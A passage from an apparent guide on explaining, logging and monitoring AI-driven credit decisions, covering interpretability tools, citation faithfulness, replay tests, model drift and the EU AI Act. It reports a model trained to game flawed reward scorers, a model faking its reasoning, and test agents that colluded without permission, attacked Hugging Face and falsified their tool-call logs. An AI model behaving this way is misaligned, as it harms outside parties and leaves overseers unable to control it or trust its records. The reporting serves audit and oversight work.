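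Even a good graph may not show one main reason for an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to give answers that would rate highly on the flawed scoring systems used in training, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The path through features for the scoring systems' biases was weak, and several stronger paths ran through ordinary recipe features. Yet suppressing the bias features alone changed the answer to "vegetables". A lender that ranked reasons by path strength could therefore put a similar bias low on its list even when the decision depended on it.

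But graphs can expose false reasoning. In another example, a graph showed that the model had worked backwards from an answer it was meant to reach, inventing an intermediate value that would lead there. Its chain of thought looked like an ordinary calculation.

### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 paper introduces a cheaper way to read intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens. It translates the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words that they tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later:

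$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which filters out effects specific to one text. The model's own matrix $W_U$ converts final activations to token scores.

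For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the experiment on 50 factual questions that each needed one unspoken step. The exchange produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The components the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they had a disproportionate effect on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience, where information becomes available to many brain processes at once.

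Their results also show why a probe can mislead. They built probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions and split each probe into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented it from acting through the readable part.

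The lens misses computations that don't pass through these components. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the components while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks such a swap will affect. A model trained heavily on credit files might reach routine refusals without the reason ever appearing in the lens.

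The lens also reads only single tokens and doesn't show how they relate. "Credit utilisation" would appear in pieces, if at all. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and others are ambiguous. If a list contained "late", "debt" and "young", the retailer couldn't tell whether "late" counted against the applicant, or even whether it referred to a payment or to the date of the application.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the two sceptical SAE studies that share researchers. He reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited)" tool for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. He was unconvinced by some of the more detailed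 claims about how these components behave, and suspects some may not hold for other models.

### With and without the weights

The retailer can edit prompts and count the answers through a closed interface. If the supplier also returns the probabilities of output tokens, and the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, one run can replace the 50 runs in the earlier example. The supplier could study activations itself, as Anthropic does with Claude, but its customers can't repeat the work.

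With open weights, every method here is possible in principle, but some need more than the weights:

| Method | What else the retailer needs |
|---|---|
| Gradients and attention weights | Standard software |
| Probe | Labelled files and a few hours of a developer's time |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, which it computes once for each model |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained dictionary for that model, which is expensive to produce |
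| Attribution graph | A trained replacement model and a specialist to read the graph |

Public tools reduce some of these costs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia hosts an online viewer for the graphs, as well as lens results for open models. The retailer may need to train its own dictionary or replacement model if nobody has published one for the model it uses, or if it has adjusted that model's weights since one was published.

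Researchers can't use a graph of an open model such as Qwen to explain why a closed model such as Claude refused a request.

### Reasons for a regulator or customer

No method that examines activations yet produces reasons that the retailer could safely send to a declined applicant. EU law requires an account of the procedure applied to that person's data, and a US notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. An attribution graph only partly describes a substitute model, and a researcher chooses its groups by hand. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, and that checking it can take longer. A retailer with 1,000 refusals a month would need at least 1,000 hours of specialist time, and if the same success rate held, it would get satisfying accounts of about 250 refusals.

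Regulators should be especially careful with negative findings. Nationality may have affected a refusal even if the graph for that refusal contains no feature for nationality. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn of a significant chance that their method would miss the relevant computation in a safety audit.

Edited prompts come closest to providing usable reasons because they test the system that made the decision. The retailer could tell the applicant that the model declined the complete file in 46 of 50 runs, but declined it in only 6 when the note and the payment line were removed. That gives the applicant something to contest, starting with the account manager's opinion. The figures also show that the same file would sometimes have been approved, and the applicant could fairly ask why chance decided the outcome. A scorecard that uses facts extracted by the language model avoids this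 problem once those facts are fixed.

The internal methods are more useful to the developer and the auditor, who can use them to find possible problems to test. Suppose a probe can detect nationality from the model's activations. The auditor can then take 200 files and change only the details that suggest nationality. If the model declines 60 of the files in one version and 75 in the other, while repeat runs of the same version differ by only two or three, the regulator has evidence of unequal treatment that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

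## Recording what a language model application read and did

Record-keeping is the one kind of transparency that a business controls no matter who built the model. A good record lets someone reconstruct a decision months later. An auditor can edit a file and rerun the model on it only if the retailer kept the file as the model received it.

Suppose the retailer's language model now searches the lending policy as well as reading a file, looks up the applicant at a credit bureau, recommends a refusal and drafts the letter. A clerk approves the result. Three months later, the applicant complains.

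### What to store

| Item | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| One application number on every step, with times | Which steps belong to this refusal, and in what order they happened |
| The model the software requested and the model that answered | Whether the supplier had switched versions |
| The prompt's version and full text | Whether someone had changed the instructions |
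| Settings, such as temperature and maximum length | How much chance could affect the answer, and whether a limit cut it short |
| The search query and the text of every retrieved passage | Whether the model received the current policy, an old one or none |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether the model looked up the right person, and what came back |
| Approvals | Who approved the refusal, what they saw and what they changed |
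| The model's raw output and the letter as sent | Whether a mistake came from the model or from later editing |

If the model looked up the applicant with another customer's date of birth, the stored tool call shows the mistake but not why the model entered that date. A log that lists five passages and a refusal doesn't show which passage led to the refusal. The retailer can also store the model's chain of thought, but that text may omit the real cause. To find the cause, the retailer has to run experiments with the exact input recorded in the log.

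Developers call the record of all the steps in one task a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in a trace so tools from different companies can read the same records. Its *Gen AI* list covers most of the table. The list has separate fields for the requested model and the responding model, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples.

The retailer needs to record more than the list recommends. For each retrieved document, the list recommends at least an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If someone edits the lending policy in May, the identifier in a January trace may lead to the May wording. The list also has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version or for a person's approval, so the retailer has to add both.

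The names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. The retailer should therefore record which version of the names each trace uses.

### Citations that support a claim and citations the model used

Software that uses retrieval-augmented generation can number the passages it puts into the prompt and instruct the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates that number as it does any other token, so a citation is not a record of what the model used.

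In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. Suppose the draft says that the retailer declines anyone with two missed payments, and cites section 4 of the lending policy. Section 4 contains that rule, so the citation is correct. But the model may have learned from its training data that lenders often have such a rule, written the sentence from memory and then cited the matching passage. If the retailer changes the limit to three, the model might keep writing "two" and citing section 4.

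### How often the cited page supports the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched 130 questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each cited sentence and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. The share of citations with facts supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

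More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models confuse facts when combining many sources. A retailer whose model reads five policy passages is closer to the 2-call limit than the 150-call limit, but it should measure its own rate.

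These percentages depend heavily on the test and the judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which the figures ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model judges with reference labels on deliberately difficult cases. The judges' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. F1 penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected citations. People should therefore check a sample of any automatic results.

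*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used donated conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and controlled tests. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Other cited pages supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by search results the answer didn't cite, and roughly 15–20% weren't supported by anything the system had found. An investigator who has only the finished answer can't tell the last two groups apart, so the retailer should store every retrieved passage, including uncited ones.

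### How often the model used the cited passage

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, because a model can write the same text from a document or from memory. This is true of a single log entry. Rerunning the model on altered documents gives better evidence, though it still doesn't show the model's computation.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether models answered from retrieved passages or from memory. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and found a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory. They tested six open models on 800 questions each and got a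 clear result on 417 to 498 of them, depending on the model. Memory accounted for 1.2% of these answers with the smallest model and 15.7% with Llama-3.1-8B.

In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as the answers from the passages. An automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

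The rates are less certain. With one model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. Abbas and colleagues also found that leaving the true value in the passages' titles had roughly doubled the rates in their first version. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that businesses usually rent.

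Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a citation follows the meaning of a passage or just its wording. They copied four consecutive words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to him.

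Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. A citation that moves so easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from. But the test measures how easily four words can attract a citation, so it doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage it originally cited.

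### Removing one source at a time

The retailer can test which documents affected a decision by leaving each one out. Suppose the model read five documents before it recommended the refusal. The retailer takes their text from the log instead of searching again, because a new search might return something else. It runs the model 20 times with all five documents and 20 times without each one, or 120 runs in all:

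| Document removed | Refusals | Change in the share of refusals | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | – | – |
| Account manager's note | 5 of 20 | −45 points | ±28 |
| Card statement | 10 of 20 | −20 points | ±30 |
| Lending policy | 13 of 20 | −5 points | ±29 |
| Staff handbook | 14 of 20 | 0 points | ±28 |
| Delivery terms | 16 of 20 | +10 points | ±27 |

The margin comes from

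$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of refusals with and without the document, and $n$ is the number of runs for each version.

Only the note has an effect that clearly exceeds the margin. The card statement may matter, but the retailer would need more runs to find out. With 100 runs per version and the same shares, the margin would shrink to about 13 points, and a drop of 20 points would exceed it.

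The retailer could learn little from a single run of each version. Suppose the delivery terms have no effect and the model refuses 70% of the time with or without them. One run with the terms and one without would give different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the retailer could wrongly conclude that the terms had caused the refusal. It could also miss the note's effect, because only about half of the pairs of runs with and without the note (0.7 × 0.75) would produce a refusal with it and an approval without it.

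The zero for the staff handbook may mean only that the lending policy repeats its rule on missed payments. If the retailer removes both and the refusals fall to 6 of 20, the rule mattered. Abbas and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed passages one at a time. The effect was only slightly better than chance at showing whether an answer came from memory (AUC of 0.54 to 0.67), because the model could often get the same fact from another passage or from memory.

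The retailer can better test where the model got the rule by changing "two missed payments" to "four missed payments" in both documents. If the model still gives the two missed payments as grounds for refusal under the policy, it is probably relying on a rule from memory, whatever source it cites.

### Running an old decision again

The retailer can replay the ordinary code in its application exactly. If it runs the same version of the code on the stored balance and limit, it gets a utilisation of 80% every time. But the language model may give a different answer to the same prompt.

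Most applications let the model choose each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost tied, this change can determine which one the software takes, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that a seed makes the same result "more likely".

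A replayed prompt can differ from the original, for example because the software inserts today's date or the credit bureau has updated its file. The replay has to use the stored results of each tool call instead of calling the tools again.

A model that refuses a request 70% of the time would approve it in 30% of reruns, so an auditor who reruns a refused request once and gets an approval has not shown that the log is false. If 20 reruns produced no refusals, the model, the prompt or the settings would almost certainly differ from the original.

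Once the supplier retires the model version, the retailer can no longer test it. Running the stored prompt on the replacement shows only how the replacement behaves. The retailer should therefore finish its tests for any open complaints before the retirement date. It should also run removal tests on a sample of refusals while the model is in use, and keep the results. A retailer that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the weights and the software around them for as long as it wants.

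### What investigators learned from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could learn from the agents' records. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

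Matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them showed that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their chains of thought suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their tests.

The records gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts were missing small pieces of activity, and in about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test their account by running the model again.

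The retailer's application is far simpler, but the same precautions apply. The system that carries out an action should write the log entry, in a place that the language model can't edit. For important steps, the retailer can compare its log with someone else's, such as the credit bureau's list of enquiries. The investigators checked for missing records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. The retailer can do the same with 100 letters that it sent and their traces.

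### The AI Act's logging articles

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor its operation. The article doesn't list specific fields for credit scoring, so a provider has to work out which events serve those purposes, which don't explicitly include helping a rejected applicant.

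Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the retailer may not control them, so its contract should give it the right to copies.

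Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for many disputes. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. A company that had deleted its logs after six months could not have explained the procedure it had actually applied to her.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. Article 12 is worded generally enough that a regulator might disagree. The gap also matters to the retailer under the GDPR, where whether a clerk considered a case or clicked through it can determine whether a person made the decision at all. An entry that reads "approved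 by clerk 14" doesn't show which happened. The log should at least record what was on the clerk's screen, how long the case was open and how often that clerk departs from the recommendation.

### Privacy and cost

A complete trace duplicates the applicant's file and may contain more information than the file itself. The account manager's note could mention an illness or a divorce. According to OpenTelemetry, prompts, outputs and tool call details may all contain sensitive information. The GDPR requires the retailer to keep personal data only as long as it needs it, and applicants can ask for a copy of their data.

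Storing less reduces the risk but also limits what an investigator can find out. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten or filter stored prompts. Removing names and addresses loses little information, but cutting every prompt after 2,000 characters may remove the passage that caused the refusal.

One reasonable compromise is to store the full text separately from the rest of the trace, encrypt it and give access only to the people who handle complaints and audits. The retailer can delete the text on a fixed date unless a dispute is open, and keep the versions, times and hashes for longer. A hash can later confirm that a copy of a document matches the one the model read, but nobody can recover the text from it.

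Storage is usually cheap for an application like this. If each case involves 20,000 tokens, at about four characters per token, its record takes up about 80 kilobytes. At 10,000 cases a month, 25 months of records would need about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Agents that work for hours can produce millions of tokens per task, so their records are much larger.

Reading long records can cost far more than keeping them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing on language models to analyse theirs, and say the models made errors that the team did not catch for some time. The retailer can avoid most of that cost by putting the application number on every step, so that a clerk can find one refusal without searching the rest. It should also check whether its tracing software saves space by keeping only a random sample of traces. A 5% sample is enough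 to measure how fast the application runs, but 19 out of 20 applicants who complained would have no trace.

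## Keeping explanations valid while the system learns

A complete trace shows which version of the scoring model refused the applicant, and an explanation is true only of that version. Suppose the retailer retrains the model in April, and the effects of missed payments and utilisation change places. The applicant's record is the same, and so is the score:

| | March model | April model |
|---|---|---|
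| Predicted risk | 0.32, declined | 0.32, declined |
| Share of missed payments | 0.127 | 0.077 |
| Share of utilisation | 0.077 | 0.127 |
| Share of time as a customer | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Risk with no missed payments | 0.14, accepted | 0.20, declined |
| Risk with utilisation at 30% | 0.20, declined | 0.14, accepted |

The March letter correctly told the applicant that a clean payment record would have reversed the refusal. Suppose the credit bureau then deletes the two missed payments because it recorded them by mistake. The applicant reapplies in April, scores 0.20 and gets a second refusal. A clean payment record is no longer enough by then, though paying down a card would have worked.

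Because the data were wrong in March, the retailer should also rescore the March application with the March model, which gives 0.14. It can do this only if it kept that model.

### How a model goes out of date

Drift can be a change in the data alone. If the retailer starts advertising to students, more applicants will have short histories and credit cards near their limits. The old model still scores each record as before, but the explanations can change if the reference case is the average recent applicant. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Explanation Shift* that, in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its coefficient times its distance from the average. If each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.003 to the risk and average utilisation rises from 50% to 75%, the share of the applicant's 80% utilisation falls from 0.09 to 0.015. This is another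 reason to fix the reference in advance and store it with the model.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also drift. If interest rates rise, people with nearly full cards may default more often. The old model still gives the applicant 0.32, and an explanation of that score is still faithful, but the score is now too low.

Feedback is a separate problem. The system's decisions shape its next training data, because the retailer never learns whether refused applicants would have paid. Suppose the retailer's original table of eight scores matched real default rates exactly. The software accepts five of the eight combinations, so the retailer gets repayment records for only those five. A simple sum fits those records perfectly: a base of 0.08, plus 0.08 for missed payments, 0.04 for high utilisation and 0.02 for a short history.

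A model retrained on those records could therefore estimate the applicant's risk at 0.22, when the true risk is 0.32. The extra risk from combining missed payments with another weakness occurs only among people the software refused. The new model would look perfectly accurate on accepted customers, and it would still refuse the other three combinations, so no new records would correct it. If the retailer later raised the cut-off to 0.25, it would start lending to people like this applicant at a much higher risk than it expected.

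One remedy is to accept a small random sample of the people whom the software would refuse. If the retailer accepts 2 in every 100, it can count each of them as 50 people when it trains the software. This costs money, since about a third of those who resemble the applicant would default. The retailer will also accept some applicants and refuse others with the same record at random, and it should be ready to explain this. Credit bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders are cheaper, but they describe different loans.

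### Reasons that change with the random seed

The swap between March and April could have happened without any change in customers. Training often uses random samples of the data, and the seed determines which ones. When two correlated inputs are about equally useful, a different seed can change which one the model relies on.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads published in May 2026, proves in four lines that a fixed ranking can avoid this only if it leaves the order of the two inputs open. Whichever input the ranking puts first, some equally accurate model relies more on the other.

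The practical question is how often such pairs of models occur. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one correlated pair of inputs differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

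They describe 68% as a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the estimate could also be too high. They calculate that a pair whose true rate is only 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs could easily count as unstable because a few of them exceed the threshold by chance, which may explain part of the difference between small and large datasets.

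Correlation alone doesn't make the reasons unstable. Loan data from Lending Club had three correlated pairs of inputs, but none were unstable because one input in each pair clearly mattered more. But when Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income measures, such as salary and bonus, the leading reason for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 models produced it. Any single retraining may be much less likely to change the reason, since just one of the 25 models can cause a disagreement.

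The three are independent researchers and their paper is a preprint, so other teams still need to repeat the experiments. They verified the main argument with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but that doesn't show whether the experiments were sound. Peer-reviewed work supports the general idea. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues concluded in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that equally good models agree on only part of the ranking of inputs by importance.

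Fixing the seed lets the retailer reproduce the March model, but April's new records can still change the reasons. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed but trained each model on a different 80% of the records, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed varied. With no random sampling, 50 XGBoost models gave identical rankings whatever the seed.

### Averaging over 25 models

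The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train 25 models, compute SHAP values for each and report the average. But the retailer would still make decisions with one model. If half of the models resembled the March model and half the April model, missed payments and utilisation would each average a share of 0.102, and they would be tied in the explanation.

On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced order changes to below 1%. The results on real data were weaker. For two nearly identical measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the order still changed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but only 50 models were available, so each average may have contained the same ones. Its own formula gives a higher number:

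$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between two inputs, $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of models needed to keep order changes to about 5%. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the breast cancer pair, the formula gives about 120 models.

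Training 25 models takes about 25 times as much computation as training one. That is practical for a small table of inputs, and the retailer can start with five models and add more only if the order of an important pair is unclear.

The legal problem is harder to solve, because a refusal letter must give the reasons that applied in the model that made the decision, and the other 24 models had no part in it. The March model did rely more on missed payments, so a letter reporting a tie would be wrong. The retailer could instead base its decisions on the average of the risks predicted by all 25 models. The combined model's Shapley values are the averages of the individual models' values, so those averages would then explain the actual decision. If the retailer keeps using a single model, its staff can still use the averages to see when the order of two reasons is unsettled.

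### Advice that survives an update

Advice that fails after an update, like the March letter's, can lead to mistrust and questions of liability, as *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns. Even an ordinary update can cause this. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) cites evidence that advice from leading methods tends not to survive retraining.

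Part of the problem is that the search for the smallest change stops just inside the cut-off. A simple alternative is to test each suggestion on several retrained models and give only advice that works in all of them. If the applicant cuts utilisation to 30% and waits until they have been a customer for 36 months, the March model gives 0.16 and the April model gives 0.12. But the April model would have accepted the applicant after the cut in utilisation alone, so safer advice can make people wait years unnecessarily.

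*Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the model and the procedure that generates advice together, so that the advice provably survives small updates to the model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) offers weaker guarantees, which hold with a stated probability, for changes that occur naturally in retraining. It also proves an impossibility result for "targeted" changes to a model. A lender can't rely on either guarantee if an update falls outside its assumptions, which may well happen after a large change in customers' behaviour.

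The retailer can also promise to accept applicants regardless of the new model's result, for example if they make the suggested change within six months and nothing else on their record has got worse. It would sometimes lend to people whom the new model rates as too risky, and it can estimate the cost of those loans from past applications. If it makes no such promise, it should explain in the letter that the advice is based on the model in use on the date of the decision and doesn't guarantee acceptance later.

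### Monitoring explanations as well as accuracy

A twelve-payment plan takes a year to show whether a customer repays in full, so a check of accuracy can come too late. Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring explanations in the meantime. Their method keeps the model fixed and asks whether it treats new applicants differently from earlier ones:

1. Compute SHAP values for a set of earlier applicants whom the model did not train on, and for this month's applicants.
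2. Train a second model to tell from the SHAP values alone which group a person belongs to.
3. If its AUC on people it has not seen is about 0.5, it can't tell them apart. A clearly higher AUC means that the explanations have shifted.
4. Look at the second model's coefficients to see which inputs are responsible.

Comparing SHAP values can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If this year's applicants use more of their card limits but have missed fewer payments, the two effects may cancel out and leave the range of scores unchanged, even though the reasons for the scores have changed. In one artificial test, Mougan and colleagues kept the distribution of each input the same but introduced a slight correlation between two of them. Tests on the SHAP values clearly detected the change, while tests on the individual inputs did not. The method also did not flag a change in an input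 that the model didn't use.

In *Explanation Shift* (2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues trained a model to predict long commutes from Californian data for 2014 and compared it with data from 2018. California had changed least, and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. Two of the researchers worked at SCHUFA, the German credit agency, when the article appeared.

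The method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that such a change, if it happens alone, doesn't affect the model. The same records still produce the same scores and explanations, however many more people default. The retailer therefore needs several checks:

| What the retailer compares over time | Does it need repayment results? | What it can miss |
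|---|---|---|
| Each input | No | New combinations of inputs |
| Predicted risks | No | Changes that cancel out |
| Explanations | No | A new relation between records and repayment |
| Accuracy | Yes | Anything about refused applicants, and recent changes |

A shift in explanations doesn't mean that the model is wrong. It may be responding correctly to different customers, so someone has to find out what changed. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) developed a framework for that task in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*

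The same technique can help with fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that tries to predict a protected characteristic, such as sex, from the explanations. If the prediction succeeds, the model treats the groups differently, even when it refuses them equally often. The retailer could run this test on every new version, if the law allows it to use the data.

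### When the language model, documents or memory change

For a language-model application, a version includes everything that the model receives. Suppose the retailer changes its lending policy in the same week as it moves to a new language model, and refusals rise. It can separate the two causes by rerunning 200 stored files in all four combinations:

| Refusals out of 200 | Old policy | New policy |
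|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 96 |
| New model | 84 | 118 |

The new policy adds 16 refusals with the old model but 34 with the new one, perhaps because the new model follows one of the policy's rules more strictly. Averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders of making the changes, as for Shapley values, attributes 25 of the 38 extra refusals to the policy and 13 to the model. The retailer should run each file several times, because the answers can vary, and do these runs before the supplier retires the old model.

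Memory can make the system behave differently for each customer. If the application stores a summary of each conversation, a customer's remark about losing a job may affect a decision months later. The retailer can test for this by running the file with and without the stored memory.

Memory can also create a feedback loop without any training. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and stores the note "high-risk customer". When the same person applies again, the model uses the note as evidence and refuses again, although the note contains only its own earlier conclusion. The software should store facts with their source and date, and keep the model's past conclusions out of the evidence for new decisions.

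Mougan and colleagues leave open whether monitoring explanations works for text. A language model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for SHAP values because they may omit the real cause. Each month, the retailer can instead repeat its tests with planted cues and edited files on the same cases.

### What the AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. From December 2027, Article 15 will require providers of credit-scoring systems that do so to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. A model that retrains only on data from customers it accepted is an obvious candidate for these measures.

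A provider must assess a high-risk system's compliance before release, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count. A retailer that builds its own model can therefore plan monthly retraining, but it should document what may change and within what limits. If it instead buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider.

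Under the Act, an older system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, and the preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test doesn't fit older systems well, because they had no first assessment in which to plan changes.

None of these provisions specifies whether a model has changed substantially if its accuracy stays the same but the reasons for its decisions change. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that Article 13 at least requires providers to disclose unstable reasons, because they are a known circumstance that may put people's rights at risk. This reading is plausible for credit scoring, but the paper acknowledges that no regulator has reviewed it.

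### A release procedure

The retailer can apply the same procedure to a retrained scoring model and to a change in its language-model application:

1. Freeze the candidate. Give one version number to the model, the reference customer, the input bands and the explanation settings, and include the prompt and documents if there is a language model. Turn off automatic publication.
2. Compare reasons on a fixed set of cases. Run the old and new versions on the same 500 past applications, including plenty near the cut-off. Count the decisions that change, the leading reasons that change among people whom both versions refuse, and the recent letters whose advice no longer works. Compare the candidate with the first version as well, because small changes add up. When Caraker and colleagues retrained a model repeatedly on artificial data with added noise, the rank correlation with the original order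 of inputs fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31.
3. Set a limit on changes before seeing the results. Suppose the limit is 10% for leading reasons, and 45 of 300 refusals (15%) exceed it. The retailer should hold the release and retrain on unchanged data with several seeds. If that alone changes 12%, the order was never settled, and the letters should name both inputs. If it changes 2%, something in the data has probably changed. Where several candidates are about equally accurate on recent customers, the retailer can choose the one that keeps the most advice valid.
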